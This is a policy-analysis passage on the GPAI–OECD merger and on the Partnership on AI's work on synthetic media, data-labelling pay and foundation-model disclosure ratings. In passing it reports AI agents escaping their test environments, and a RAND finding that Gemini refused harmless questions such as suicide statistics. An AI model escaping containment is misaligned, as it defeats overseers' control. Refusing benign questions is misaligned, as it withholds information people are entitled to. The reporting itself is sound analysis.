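The immediate cause of the merger was the expiry, in December 2023, of an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD for the OECD to host the secretariat. The Global Partnership's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the concept note for the merger, records that talks on a replacement failed and that members extended the old arrangement by six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then offered two options. The Global Partnership could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name.

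The governments chose the merger in March 2024. Their officials approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as consent. The hosting agreement was due to expire on 30 June.

The OECD based its argument for the merger more on future benefits than on the partnership's first four years. In *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024), Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that the merger gave the work "an institutional home" and would make it cheaper for developing countries to join. The contribution for members outside the OECD did fall, from €54,000 to €20,000 a year. OECD countries already support the work through the organisation's core budget.

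The new dues raise very little. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore were the members outside the OECD at the time of the merger, and Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since. If all eight pay, the dues total €160,000 a year, a small fraction of what Wyckoff thinks such a body needs. The merger has therefore made the budget more stable by making the Global Partnership dependent on the OECD.

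### Who decides now

The Global Partnership now has three governing bodies. Ministers meet in the Council, which sets the general direction. The Plenary, where every member government is represented, meets at least twice a year and approves the work programme, reports and new members. Between Plenary meetings, a Steering Group of interested governments, experts and outside groups prepares proposals, and any of these participants may suggest a project. The expert community sits below these bodies and combines the Global Partnership's experts with the OECD's network.

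| | Under the 2022 terms | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How governments decide | By a two-thirds vote if anyone objects | By consensus |
| Experts' formal power | Half the votes on the Steering Committee | Seats on a Steering Group that makes no decisions |
| How experts join | A government nominates them or they apply | A government nominates them or the secretariat invites them |
| Who writes the main reports | The experts leading the project | The OECD secretariat, in consultation with experts |
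| Who approves them | The experts leading the project | The member governments |
| Who pays for the centres | Their own governments | Their own governments |

The merger addresses the complaint about unequal say, since no pair of countries now runs the work. It also moves power from experts to governments. Outside groups gained regular places in the Plenary but no vote, while consensus gives each government a veto. Science|Business pointed out that a single country could block a new member, and under the same rule it could also block a report.

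A proposal like the one on detecting AI output would be harder to publish under these rules. The secretariat would first draft an outline with the experts and take it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments. It would then write the full report, which the Plenary would have to approve before publication. A single government that opposed new duties for its AI companies could block it. An approved report would have much more authority than one that represented only its authors' views, but its recommendations would probably be less demanding.

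The concept note also allows experts to publish work outside the official programme, under a related brand with its own logo. Members get three weeks to comment on this work, and the Global Partnership's budget does not fund it. Much of the work of the centres, which now include one in Tokyo, is of this kind. *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes a network of laboratories that study AI's effects on work, and a project for students that began under the old future of work group. The centres also still hold innovation workshops. At the 2025 workshop, 12 groups designed projects on subjects such as multilingual AI and open-source AI, according to *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop*.

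### The 2026 ministerial meeting

Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. The meeting was closed to the public, and its co-chairs, Singapore and Korea, published the *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, the Global Partnership had issued declarations from New Delhi and Belgrade. Ministers praised the merger as a success and welcomed the two new members. The co-chairs did not explain how members had applied the joining conditions, which require a country's work on responsible AI to be "grounded in human rights". Human rights groups might well object that Saudi Arabia does not meet this requirement.

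The priorities the ministers named were mostly information services for governments. They wanted better tracking of AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, and more analysis of AI agents. They also wanted research on AI in agriculture and an AI Policy Toolkit to help both member and non-member countries. Only one priority, the Hiroshima framework, involves companies describing their own safety practices. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for organisations developing advanced AI.

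### What it produces with the OECD

Most of these services appear on the OECD.AI website, which now carries the Global Partnership's name alongside the OECD's. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from news reports around the world. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm. Governments can use the monitor to see what kinds of failure are occurring and where. Like PAI's AI Incident Database, it depends on press coverage, so it is likely to miss failures in countries with little technology reporting.

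The Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is for people who build or test systems. A developer worried about bias in its training data, for example, can look there for software to measure it. At the India summit, the OECD and partners including the Mozilla Foundation, Mistral AI and the UK AI Security Institute invited people worldwide to submit open-source tools, according to *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The catalogue comes closest to the practical help that governments wanted from the experts in 2020. It shows which tools are available, but someone would have to survey developers to find out which ones they use.

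The Policy Navigator covers AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National officials supply entries and OECD analysts edit them, so coverage is wide but accuracy is uneven. Its entry for the *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes two centres, in Montreal and Paris, although an OECD analyst updated it in May 2026, well after the Tokyo centre had joined.

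The Policy Toolkit was still in development in February 2026 but was on the website by December. It helps officials map their country's AI policies, choose priorities and look up examples from elsewhere. Also in December, OECD.AI published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which was prompted by recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments.

OECD.AI describes the OECD.AI Index as an assessment of countries' progress in implementing the OECD's recommendation on AI. The recommendation contains five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI, such as transparency and accountability, and five policies for governments, such as funding research and preparing workers for change. The index is the service that a reader could most easily mistake for a measure of company conduct, but a government can make good progress on research and training while companies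 in its territory disclose very little. Members can comment on new databases before they go live, so the governments that the index assesses presumably had a say in its design.

Some of the newer research looks more closely at what organisations do. For the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026), researchers interviewed organisations in several regions and sectors about how they develop, use and govern AI agents. Interviews can uncover practices and difficulties that do not appear in any public document, but the findings depend on who agrees to talk and how candid they are. Interviews also do not produce a common set of answers that outsiders could use to compare companies.

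## Endorsing guidance and acting on it

Endorsing guidance and adopting it both differ from complying with it, which means that an organisation's practice matches the guidance, whatever the reason.

Endorsement is the easiest to prove, because the public statement is the evidence. Proving compliance requires comparing the organisation's practice with the guidance, and the result is more convincing if the person who does this works elsewhere. Proving adoption requires a dated change and some sign that the guidance prompted it, such as an internal plan that refers to the guidance.

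A broadcaster that had labelled AI-generated images for years would already comply with new guidance on labelling, without adopting anything. A company that raised its workers' pay halfway to a recommended level would have adopted the guidance in part but would not comply with it.

### The synthetic media framework

PAI's guidance on synthetic media offers the most material for distinguishing between endorsing guidance and acting on it, because PAI required its supporters to write about what they had done. Synthetic media are images, sound and video generated or altered, usually with AI. *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) contains 20 practices. Three apply to everyone, and the rest depend on an organisation's role.

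| Role | Examples | Main practices |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Toolmakers, open-source developers, app stores | Explain what the tools can do and their risks; publish rules for users; make "best efforts" to embed signs of AI use in the output |
| Creators | Studios, artists, activists | Disclose synthetic elements, especially where they change how people perceive the content; explain how the people shown gave consent, except in reasonable art or satire |
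| Publishers with editorial control | Broadcasters, newspapers | Label synthetic media so clearly that no reasonable viewer could be misled; make sure that the people shown have consented; act quickly after publishing something harmful by mistake |
| Platforms for other people's content | Social networks | Use "reasonable" methods to find harmful synthetic media; label it, show it to fewer people or remove it; teach users about it |

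Publishers and platforms should tell their audiences when they confidently detect synthetic content. PAI distinguishes direct disclosure, which people can see or hear (such as a label or spoken announcement), from indirect disclosure, which is usually for software (such as a hidden watermark or a signed record of a file's origin).

An outsider can easily check whether a platform has published a policy on synthetic media, but it is much harder to judge whether a toolmaker has made its best efforts or whether a platform's methods are reasonable. PAI also describes the framework as "grounded in existing norms and practices", so some supporters probably complied with much of it before they endorsed it. For example, PAI recommends the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe had helped found the coalition two years before the framework appeared, so its use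 of the standard in the Firefly image generator is weak evidence that the framework had an effect.

### What supporters agree to

The framework has 18 supporters, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok, the BBC and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Ten of the 18 joined at its launch in February 2023. According to the web edition, *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Partnership on AI (PAI) expects supporters to join a group that discusses the practices, attend one or two meetings in 2023, and contribute a case example every year. Supporters don't have to promise to follow the practices. PAI compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and says it will not audit or certify anyone.

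The case studies are therefore the only part of the arrangement that produces evidence. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), who both worked for PAI, acknowledge that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation. They write that PAI could not force supporters to follow the guidance but could enforce the requirement to report.

PAI gave the first group of case writers a template, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), in which they had to describe a challenge, explain which principles they had applied to it and say what had made the framework difficult to use. They also had to say whether the framework had improved any of their processes or policies. PAI did not ask when a practice began or what the organisation would have done without the framework. It did ask which other policies had guided the organisation,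 but answering was optional, although the answer would help to separate PAI's influence from that of others.

The writers chose their own subjects, and could write about a whole policy or a single difficult decision. PAI's staff reviewed the drafts and "pushed emphatically for more detail", according to Leibowicz and Cardona. Both hoped that civil society groups outside PAI could press the writers for details in future. For these drafts, each organisation described its own conduct, and the main reviewer was PAI, which wanted the framework to succeed.

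Ten supporters' case studies came out in March 2024, five more that November and the last three in 2025. PAI also wrote one itself, on elections. Five of the 18 supporters are civil society or research groups that mostly wrote about other people's media, so at most 13 case studies could show a supporter adopting the framework. Supporters originally committed to one case study a year, but PAI lists only one from each. A second round would have let readers compare the same organisation's practice at two dates.

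The case studies were also meant to improve the framework. Leibowicz and Cardona list six changes that future versions might include, such as a clearer threshold for when an edit is "synthetic enough" to need a label. PAI had planned to review the framework yearly, but the wording of the practices in the web edition has barely changed since February 2023.

### Labels at Google and Meta

Google's case study concerns direct disclosure. Before choosing labels for YouTube, Search and its advertising business, Google researched how people interpret them. According to the Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, Google had to consider two side effects. When some images carry an AI label, people may assume every image without one is authentic. And because people know fakes are common, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's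 dividend.

Google concluded that a label that shows only whether AI was involved can make it harder for users to judge what to trust. It still recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. In other cases, it prefers to give more context, such as where an image came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared.

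Google's labels fit the framework's practice on telling audiences about synthetic content, which is some evidence of compliance. They are weaker evidence that Google adopted the practice from the framework, because PAI itself credits Google's research with shaping the labels' design. Google may also have influenced PAI, which later recommended that organisations go beyond simple AI labels.

Meta learned a similar lesson after it began marking posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. Photographers and other creators complained when the label appeared on pictures with only minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

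Meta's labels also show how hard it is to identify a single cause. Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Outlines Proactive Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content* reported that when Meta announced the labels in February 2024, it said the invisible markers in its own AI images were in line with PAI's best practices. But Axios' *Facebook, Instagram posts with AI-generated images will be labeled, Meta says* (2024) reported that Meta was under pressure to strengthen its policies before that year's elections, including from its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* links the wider labelling to a recommendation from the Board, along with the company's own policy work and talks with outsiders. PAI may have influenced the technical details, but Meta would probably have introduced some kind of label without it.

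### A burning flag and two broadcasters

Code for Africa, a nonprofit that works on digital democracy, wrote about an advertisement from South Africa's May 2024 election. In it, the main opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, showed the national flag burning to suggest that life would get worse under the ruling party. Many voters were outraged, and the president called the video treasonous. Code for Africa argued that creators should disclose all AI-generated or edited content, and that newsrooms should train their staff and update their policies. It wanted the institutions that make and distribute such media to be responsible for explaining it, instead of leaving audiences to work it out.

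PAI described the video as AI-generated, but this is disputed. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, quoted an advertising executive who thought the makers had used ordinary animation tools: "Honestly if it was made using AI it would be considerably better." The argument for disclosure doesn't depend entirely on whether they used AI, because PAI's definition of synthetic media also covers content made by other means. But viewers were angry about the burning of a national symbol, and a label might not have calmed them much. PAI accepts that Code for Africa's recommendations could not have prevented the video. The party was not a supporter of the framework, so the case illustrates a problem the framework addresses but isn't evidence that anyone followed it.

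Two public broadcasters made opposite choices about using AI to hide people's identities. The BBC used it to swap the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. The narrator announced this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. Canada's CBC considered using AI to disguise a news source but decided against it, partly because its audience was not yet familiar with the technology and partly because it had concerns about the software provider.

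Both decisions are compatible with the framework. This is reasonable, because PAI wants organisations to use judgement, but an outsider could not have used the framework to predict either decision. The BBC's captions are easy to check by watching the programme, but finding out whether the BBC added them because of PAI would require knowing its earlier practice with anonymous interviewees and what its editors discussed.

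The dates are clearer for OpenAI, which endorsed the framework in 2023 and began attaching C2PA records to images from its DALL·E generator in 2024. That order is consistent with OpenAI acting on the guidance it had endorsed. However, Leibowicz and Cardona's source for the change is OpenAI's statement on the 2024 elections, and the elections gave the company another strong reason to act.

### PAI's own conclusions

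PAI drew the cases together in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), which makes 30 recommendations under seven themes. PAI wants organisations to research how people understand labels, to give context as well as a label, and to concentrate on the most dangerous content, such as election fakes and child sexual abuse material. It also recommends seeking consent from real people even when their images are already public. PAI cautions that the recommendations come from a "limited sample" and are its own, so the 18 supporters have not necessarily endorsed them.

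PAI also claims four effects on organisations. A dating app got better at confirming that profiles were real and prepared for an influx of AI profiles. A newsroom better understood how to fit AI risks into its existing standards, a social media platform could better explain synthetic media, and a human rights group could better explain how artists should obtain consent. Only the dating app's improvement is clearly a change to a product, and PAI gives no figures for it, such as the number of fake profiles before and after. The other three are gains in understanding, which may lead to different conduct later.

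The new recommendations would produce better evidence than the case studies did. PAI now advises builders, creators and distributors to publish regular compliance reports, audit themselves and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. It never required the framework's supporters to do any of these things.

### DeepMind and the people who label data

PAI's strongest documented claim that a company adopted its guidance concerns data enrichment, the work of labelling data and checking AI outputs. Companies often buy this work through online platforms for low pay. PAI published recommendations for data enrichment in 2021. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, then worked with PAI to turn them into company policy, as Jindal (2022) of PAI describes in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*.

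The recommendations became two pages of guidelines, which DeepMind tested with two research teams before introducing them across the company. A researcher planning a project must now submit the design to a group of DeepMind staff that includes lawyers and security specialists. The researcher can ask for exceptions to most of the guidelines, but not to paying a local living wage or giving workers a way to raise problems. DeepMind also banned rejecting large batches of work without a reason. Such rejections can cost workers their wages and lower their ratings on a platform. The company would use only suppliers in regions where workers receive cash rather than gift cards.

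These are specific, dated changes, but some were difficult to carry out in full. Some platforms show only a worker's country, so researchers may have to use a national average even though living costs vary widely within a country. Platforms also limited how far researchers could stay in contact with workers or rehire them.

The evidence comes from the two organisations that did the work, DeepMind and PAI, which published their accounts on the same day. In *Best practices for data enrichment*, Paterson and Hawkins (2022), who led the project at DeepMind, write that the new process "has enhanced the experience of the people involved". Jindal is more cautious, saying that the effect on workers is difficult to assess immediately. PAI interviewed and surveyed DeepMind's researchers, who mostly liked the new process, but it was still hoping to get feedback from workers. PAI also says it is not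 in a position to audit AI developers. So there is good evidence that DeepMind adopted new rules, but little that workers were better off.

DeepMind would probably have written some rules anyway. It had an ethics committee for experiments on human participants, but the procedures did not suit paid workers. The team that reviewed such projects was already trying to build a parallel set of guidelines, which it expected to save researchers' time and improve the data. PAI probably influenced the content of the rules more than DeepMind's decision to have them. Its detailed recommendations on pay, instructions and communication were ready when the company needed them, and without PAI the rules might well have focused less on workers and more on data quality.

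Pressure was also growing across the field. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) examined papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that used crowdsourced workers. (Hawkins also co-wrote DeepMind's account.) In 2021, the organisers introduced a checklist that asked authors for workers' estimated hourly wage and the total spent on pay. The share of these papers that disclosed pay rose from 4 of 34 in 2020 to 26 of 48 in 2021. The checklist also covered ethics review, but the share of papers that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. Disclosure remained rare at ICLR, another leading conference, which had introduced a more general code of ethics.

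The numbers are small, and reporting a wage does not raise it. Still, the rise in pay disclosure suggests that asking researchers a precise question can change what they report within a year, at least when they have to answer it to get a paper published. The rise is also a reason to doubt that PAI alone led DeepMind to consider workers' pay.

### OPT-175B and ABOUT ML

The evidence of PAI's influence is weaker in two other examples. According to PAI's anniversary timeline, Meta cited PAI's 2021 norms for publishing AI research responsibly when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The citation is evidence that people at Meta knew about the norms and thought they were worth mentioning.

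In the timeline, PAI does not identify anything that Meta did differently as a result. To show that the norms changed Meta's plans, one would want a release plan from before its staff read them, or an account from someone who worked on the release. Careful publication was also not a new idea, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, two years before PAI's norms appeared. Meta may have followed the norms closely, or cited them to support a decision it had already made.

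ABOUT ML is PAI's project on documenting AI systems, including the data and methods behind them. PAI ran three pilots in 2022, with the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the financial software company Intuit, and Biologit, which makes drug-safety software. PAI says the pilots "examine the AI transparency practices" of these organisations. It makes a stronger claim about DeepMind, which it says "adopts" PAI's recommendations.

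A pilot can show whether documentation is practical and which parts confuse staff. It becomes adoption if the organisation keeps documenting its systems afterwards, but the timeline doesn't show whether this happened. Organisations that agree to a pilot are probably already interested in documentation, so some might have improved theirs without PAI. A follow-up a few years later, with examples of documents from before and after the pilot, would answer most of these questions.

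### When governments take up guidance

PAI can also influence companies through governments. It deliberately gave policymakers only a small part in drafting the synthetic media framework, but they were an intended audience. The evidence for this influence is mostly citations and PAI's own statements about its role.

The Partnership on AI says in its annual report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and guidance, cited the Partnership's 2025 study in a report. The study examines how companies document the effects of foundation models after release. The citation shows that officials found the study useful, but not that it changed their advice. They may have cited it, for example, to support a point they already intended to make.

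In an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative, *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Claire Leibowicz, then PAI's head of AI and media integrity, made a stronger claim about NIST, saying that PAI had "greatly shaped the thinking and writing" of a working group on synthetic content. As a participant, Leibowicz was well placed to know, but also had an interest in PAI's success. The interviewer had an interest too, since the Content Authenticity Initiative is led by Adobe, which supports the framework. The claim would be easy to believe if PAI had proposed a passage that then appeared in the group's text. Even then, NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the immediate result would be more guidance for companies to consider.

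The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI matters more, because companies can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Taking part in the drafting gave PAI a chance to influence the wording, which a citation in a finished report does not. PAI's annual report describes its participation as "Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice", but the European Commission's approval of the finished code does not show which participants' suggestions were adopted.

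The successive drafts are public, so a researcher could check them for a specific proposal from PAI's comments, such as one on reporting incidents. If the proposal was missing from one draft and appeared in the next in words close to PAI's, that would be good evidence of influence, provided nobody else had suggested the same wording. This method would miss anything PAI achieved in conversation, such as persuading the drafters to keep a passage that companies wanted to remove.

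## How the Partnership on AI measures companies' disclosures

To find out how common a practice is, PAI reads what AI companies publish and counts how many show signs of following it. It has done this twice, in progress reports from 2025 and April 2026. Both reports cover the period after a company releases a foundation model, and what the public can learn about who uses the model, what they use it for and what goes wrong.

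PAI picked the period after release because documentation was weakest there. Before release, many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes the model and how they tested it. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya, found no comparable standard for describing a model's effects once people are using it. Governments need information about these effects to write proportionate rules. A lawmaker worried about AI-generated sexual images of real people, for example, would want to know what share of prompts produce them.

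### How the 2025 report rated the field

PAI drew up its list of practices with a working group of 18 organisations, and held a workshop with companies, civil society groups and academics. It split the list's four practices into 18 smaller activities, which it calls processes. Some are stricter than the deployment guidance they build on. For example, Pratt and Tanjaya looked for published usage statistics, which the guidance's baseline does not require.

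They then chose 12 model providers. Seven represented open models: the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI. The other five, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI, represented models with restricted access. For each process, Pratt and Tanjaya searched public documents for evidence that a provider had adopted it. They also asked the providers to check the facts and add anything missing, but Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond.

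The rating for a process depends on how many of the 12 providers had adopted it by November 2024. The rating is "none" for no providers, "low" for one to three, "medium" for four to six, and "high" for seven or more. A process is also rated "low" if providers have adopted it only in part.

| Practice | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; watermarks or other identifiers | Usage statistics by place, sector or purpose; information on applications built with the model | | |
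| Enable and share research on effects on society | | Reporting on labour, on the environment and on synthetic content | Disclosing outside researchers' access | Disclosing money and staff committed to the subject |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Systematic reporting of incidents to a third party | Summaries of internal reports | Monitoring for incidents; monitoring for violations | |
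| Share user feedback | | Disclosing how the company follows up; incentives to give feedback | Summaries of feedback | Disclosing how people can give feedback |

The remaining process, surveying people about how they use models, has no rating because regulators and researchers can do it without the providers.

Eleven of the 17 rated processes were rated "none" or "low". Several companies said they monitored for incidents, but few published even a summary of what they found, and none systematically reported incidents to a third party. Companies were evidently collecting a good deal of information without sharing it. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where a company had a business reason for it, such as gathering feedback it could use to train its models.

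They give several reasons why companies share so little. Nobody had agreed on what counts as a serious incident or who should report it. The firm that builds an application often holds the usage data, but privacy rules or competition may stop it from sharing that data with the model's developer. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and attract legal scrutiny. The provider of an open model may be unable to see how people use it on their own computers.

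Voluntary action by companies isn't enough to solve some of these problems, so Pratt and Tanjaya also made recommendations to governments. They wanted governments to commit money by September 2025 to monitoring models after release, to have a plan by March 2026 for tracking incidents, and to extend the monitoring by March 2027 to how people use the most capable or risky models. They pointed to the US system for sampling reports of car crashes as the kind of infrastructure AI lacks.

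### From evidence to a rating

To be rated as having adopted the process on usage statistics, a provider has to report overall figures on how people use its model, broken down by place, sector or purpose, including high-risk uses.

Pratt and Tanjaya found one good example. Anthropic had analysed a million conversations with Clio, its privacy-preserving tool, and published the results by purpose and language. Meta had published much less. It reported that use of its Llama models through its main cloud partners had more than doubled between May and July 2024, which shows growth but not what people used the models for. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI had all told Stanford researchers that they did not share usage data externally, though Stability AI added that it might release some figures for its video service after reaching certain milestones.

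The process received a "low" rating based on one substantial example, from Anthropic, and one partial example, from Meta. It would probably have received the same rating if Anthropic had published nothing, because Meta's partial figure would have been enough. It would also have been rated "low" if three providers had published reports as full as Anthropic's.

The rating gives no information about individual companies, but the annex shows that Anthropic had published an analysis and that four other firms had declined to publish anything similar. Anthropic did the analysis itself, on data that outsiders cannot see. The annex lists no usage statistics from OpenAI, but some may exist, because Pratt and Tanjaya describe the annex as incomplete. They also link to a spreadsheet with more of their evidence.

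Only five of the 12 providers represented restricted models, whose use a company can most easily observe. If all five had published excellent statistics and the open providers had published none, the process would still have received only "medium" on this scale. Pratt and Tanjaya say that open and restricted models need different practices and discuss the differences in their commentary, but they combine both in a single rating.

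Some ratings also depend on judgements about what counts. Google's SynthID puts hidden watermarks in AI-generated images, audio, text and video, yet the process on watermarks and identifiers received a rating of "none". Pratt and Tanjaya list SynthID as a relevant tool that "does not count as being adopted by a model provider". They may have wanted evidence that Google used the watermarks to track where its models' output went, since the process covers tracking as well as marking. A different reviewer could reasonably have given Google partial credit, which would have raised the rating to "low".

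### Leaders and the rest in 2026

For the second report, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They kept the four practices but divided them into 19 processes, according to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026). They also dropped BigCode and Inflection from the list of providers and added Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek. The new list has 13 providers and includes Chinese developers, whose models the first report had left out.

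The ratings changed more than the list did. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) mainly compares the progress of "practice leaders" with that of the rest of the field.

| Practice | Practice leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate (PAI gives both) |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
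| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI's summary page presents these ratings twice, and the two versions differ on how well the rest of the field shares usage information. PAI's written finding that the rest "often lags" fits the "limited" rating slightly better, but it covers all four practices, so it does not settle which rating is correct. The full report is worth checking before quoting either one.

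The summary also does not name the leaders or explain how PAI chose them. If PAI picked the companies with the best disclosures, they were bound to score higher, but the size of the gap would still be informative. The leaders are one or two grades ahead on usage information, depending on which version is right, while PAI found no gap on research and feedback.

The ratings from the two years are also difficult to compare. The 2025 ratings describe how many providers had adopted a process, while the 2026 ratings describe how much progress a group made on a whole practice. A company that already published detailed statistics might make only moderate progress, and one that started from nothing might make significant progress and still publish very little. The list of providers differs slightly too. A "low" in 2025 followed by a "moderate" in 2026 therefore does not show that the field has improved.

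PAI's written findings are clearer. It reports that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown. They voluntarily share some security incidents, but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They have warned about risks to entry-level jobs, but haven't published research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. Companies seem more willing to publish facts that make their products look important than facts that make them look dangerous, though security is a partial exception.

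*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gives a less encouraging picture of one of these practices. It examined what developers and outsiders publish when they evaluate models for social effects such as bias and environmental costs. Many developers reported no such evaluations, and reporting became less frequent and less detailed across successive models from the same developer. This does not contradict PAI's "moderate" rating for research on social effects, because PAI looked at a company's publications more broadly. A developer could publish an impressive study of AI and jobs while releasing each new model with less information about bias. But the result is a good reason not to take PAI's rating as a sign that disclosure is improving overall.

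### Grading groups on what companies publish

Pratt and Tanjaya say they rated the field in 2025 instead of individual companies because they worried that yes-or-no scores would miss important differences, and because they wanted to keep attention on overall progress. The focus on overall progress is sound if the main audience is governments, which need to know where voluntary disclosure is failing. The worry about yes-or-no scores is a weaker reason, because each rating already rests on a yes-or-no judgement about every company. Adding up those judgements hides the differences between companies without making the judgements more subtle.

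Group ratings probably also make companies more willing to discuss their difficulties with PAI, because it is not about to rank them. But the ratings put little pressure on any particular company, even though PAI wants its progress reports to increase accountability. A customer choosing between two providers, for example, cannot use a grade that covers 12 of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by contrast, scores companies by name, from 95 for IBM down to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, neither of which is among PAI's 13 companies.

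PAI's ratings also measure disclosure much better than conduct. Pratt and Tanjaya give the example of two companies that both say they monitor for policy violations but use algorithms with very different error rates. Both would count as having adopted the process, because the ratings don't measure quality. A third company with an excellent system would not count unless it disclosed the system publicly or told PAI about it.

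PAI notes in the 2026 report that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly involve private disclosure, which a review of public documents misses. A company could tell a regulator about every serious incident and still look bad in such a review. PAI accepts that some information should go only to trusted parties, since a full report on a security flaw could expose users' data. It still measures public disclosure because, it argues, private disclosure cannot create trust and accountability by itself. That is a good argument for publishing summaries, but the number of documents a company publishes doesn't measure safety.

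PAI gets about half its revenue from companies, and at least five of the 13 providers it assessed in 2026 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are paying partners. Staff from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI were also in the working group that helped PAI develop the practices for 2025, and PAI then assessed all five organisations. Their knowledge of which data a provider can collect was useful, but being in the group also gave them a chance to steer the list away from practices that would be awkward for them.

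There is no sign that PAI favoured its funders in the ratings. It rated three processes "none", and Anthropic, the firm it cited most often as an example in 2025, is not on its partner list. PAI also kept control of the text, although it accepted the vast majority of more than 100 comments on the draft. Any bias would more likely affect the choice of practices or the decision not to grade firms individually. A review of public documents is fairly easy to repeat, so researchers not funded by AI companies could score each provider separately against the same list of practices and check whether they reach the same totals.

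### Comparing named companies on self-harm

PAI has been more willing to name companies when it is not grading them. Its work on how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm began with a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices on 5 and 6 March 2026. More than 50 people attended, including staff from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or organisation without consent.

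For the workshop, Saltz and Leibowicz compared six companies' public policies as of February 2026 (*AI and Suicide Prevention*, 2026). They stressed that the comparison was not a "leaderboard".

| Company | What its public documents describe |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Software that detects signs of suicide or self-harm and brings up a banner with crisis resources |
| DeepSeek | No policy on self-harm in its terms of use |
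| Google | Filters that send the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| Meta | Safety tools for Llama that outside developers can switch on or leave off |
| OpenAI | Empathetic replies, crisis hotlines and "grounding" exercises to help a person cope with distress |
| xAI | A ban on promoting self-harm, and crisis resources that it reportedly shows inconsistently |

This is more useful than a grade for seeing how the companies differ. Most offer a crisis line, but they disagree about whether the chatbot should then keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that clinicians try to stay with a person until someone else can take over, and that a chatbot that shows a phone number and ends the conversation may leave a user feeling abandoned.

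Besides company policies, Saltz and Leibowicz describe tests of what chatbots do. In a 2025 study, RAND Corporation researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions that carried different levels of risk. Gemini often refused to answer even harmless ones, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about how lethal different methods are. Another assessment that year, by the child safety group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, found that chatbots had become better at responding to a single explicit message but kept missing warning signs that emerged gradually over a long conversation. A company's policy would not reveal either problem. One weakness of the tests is that companies may have changed their models by the time the results appear.

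PAI followed this in June with *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which sorts companies' responses into six types and compares the policies of specific firms. PAI based it partly on its own analysis and partly on what company representatives said at the workshop. The representatives could describe internal practices that no public document mentions, such as how a company weighs protecting a user's privacy against assessing the risk to that person. But the confidentiality rule makes it hard for outsiders to check a claim from the workshop, because they may not know which company made it. The progress reports, by contrast, can draw on little beyond what a company is willing to publish or confirm.

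The workshop's participants wanted a common benchmark for the whole industry, and broadly agreed that it was not enough for AI companies to measure their own systems by their own criteria. They also discussed having a trusted third party hold sensitive records of conversations and make them available to researchers. This would take PAI beyond comparing documents by letting researchers see how chatbots respond to real people in distress, but it would be much harder to arrange because the conversations are so private.

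### The Progress Hub and the annual report

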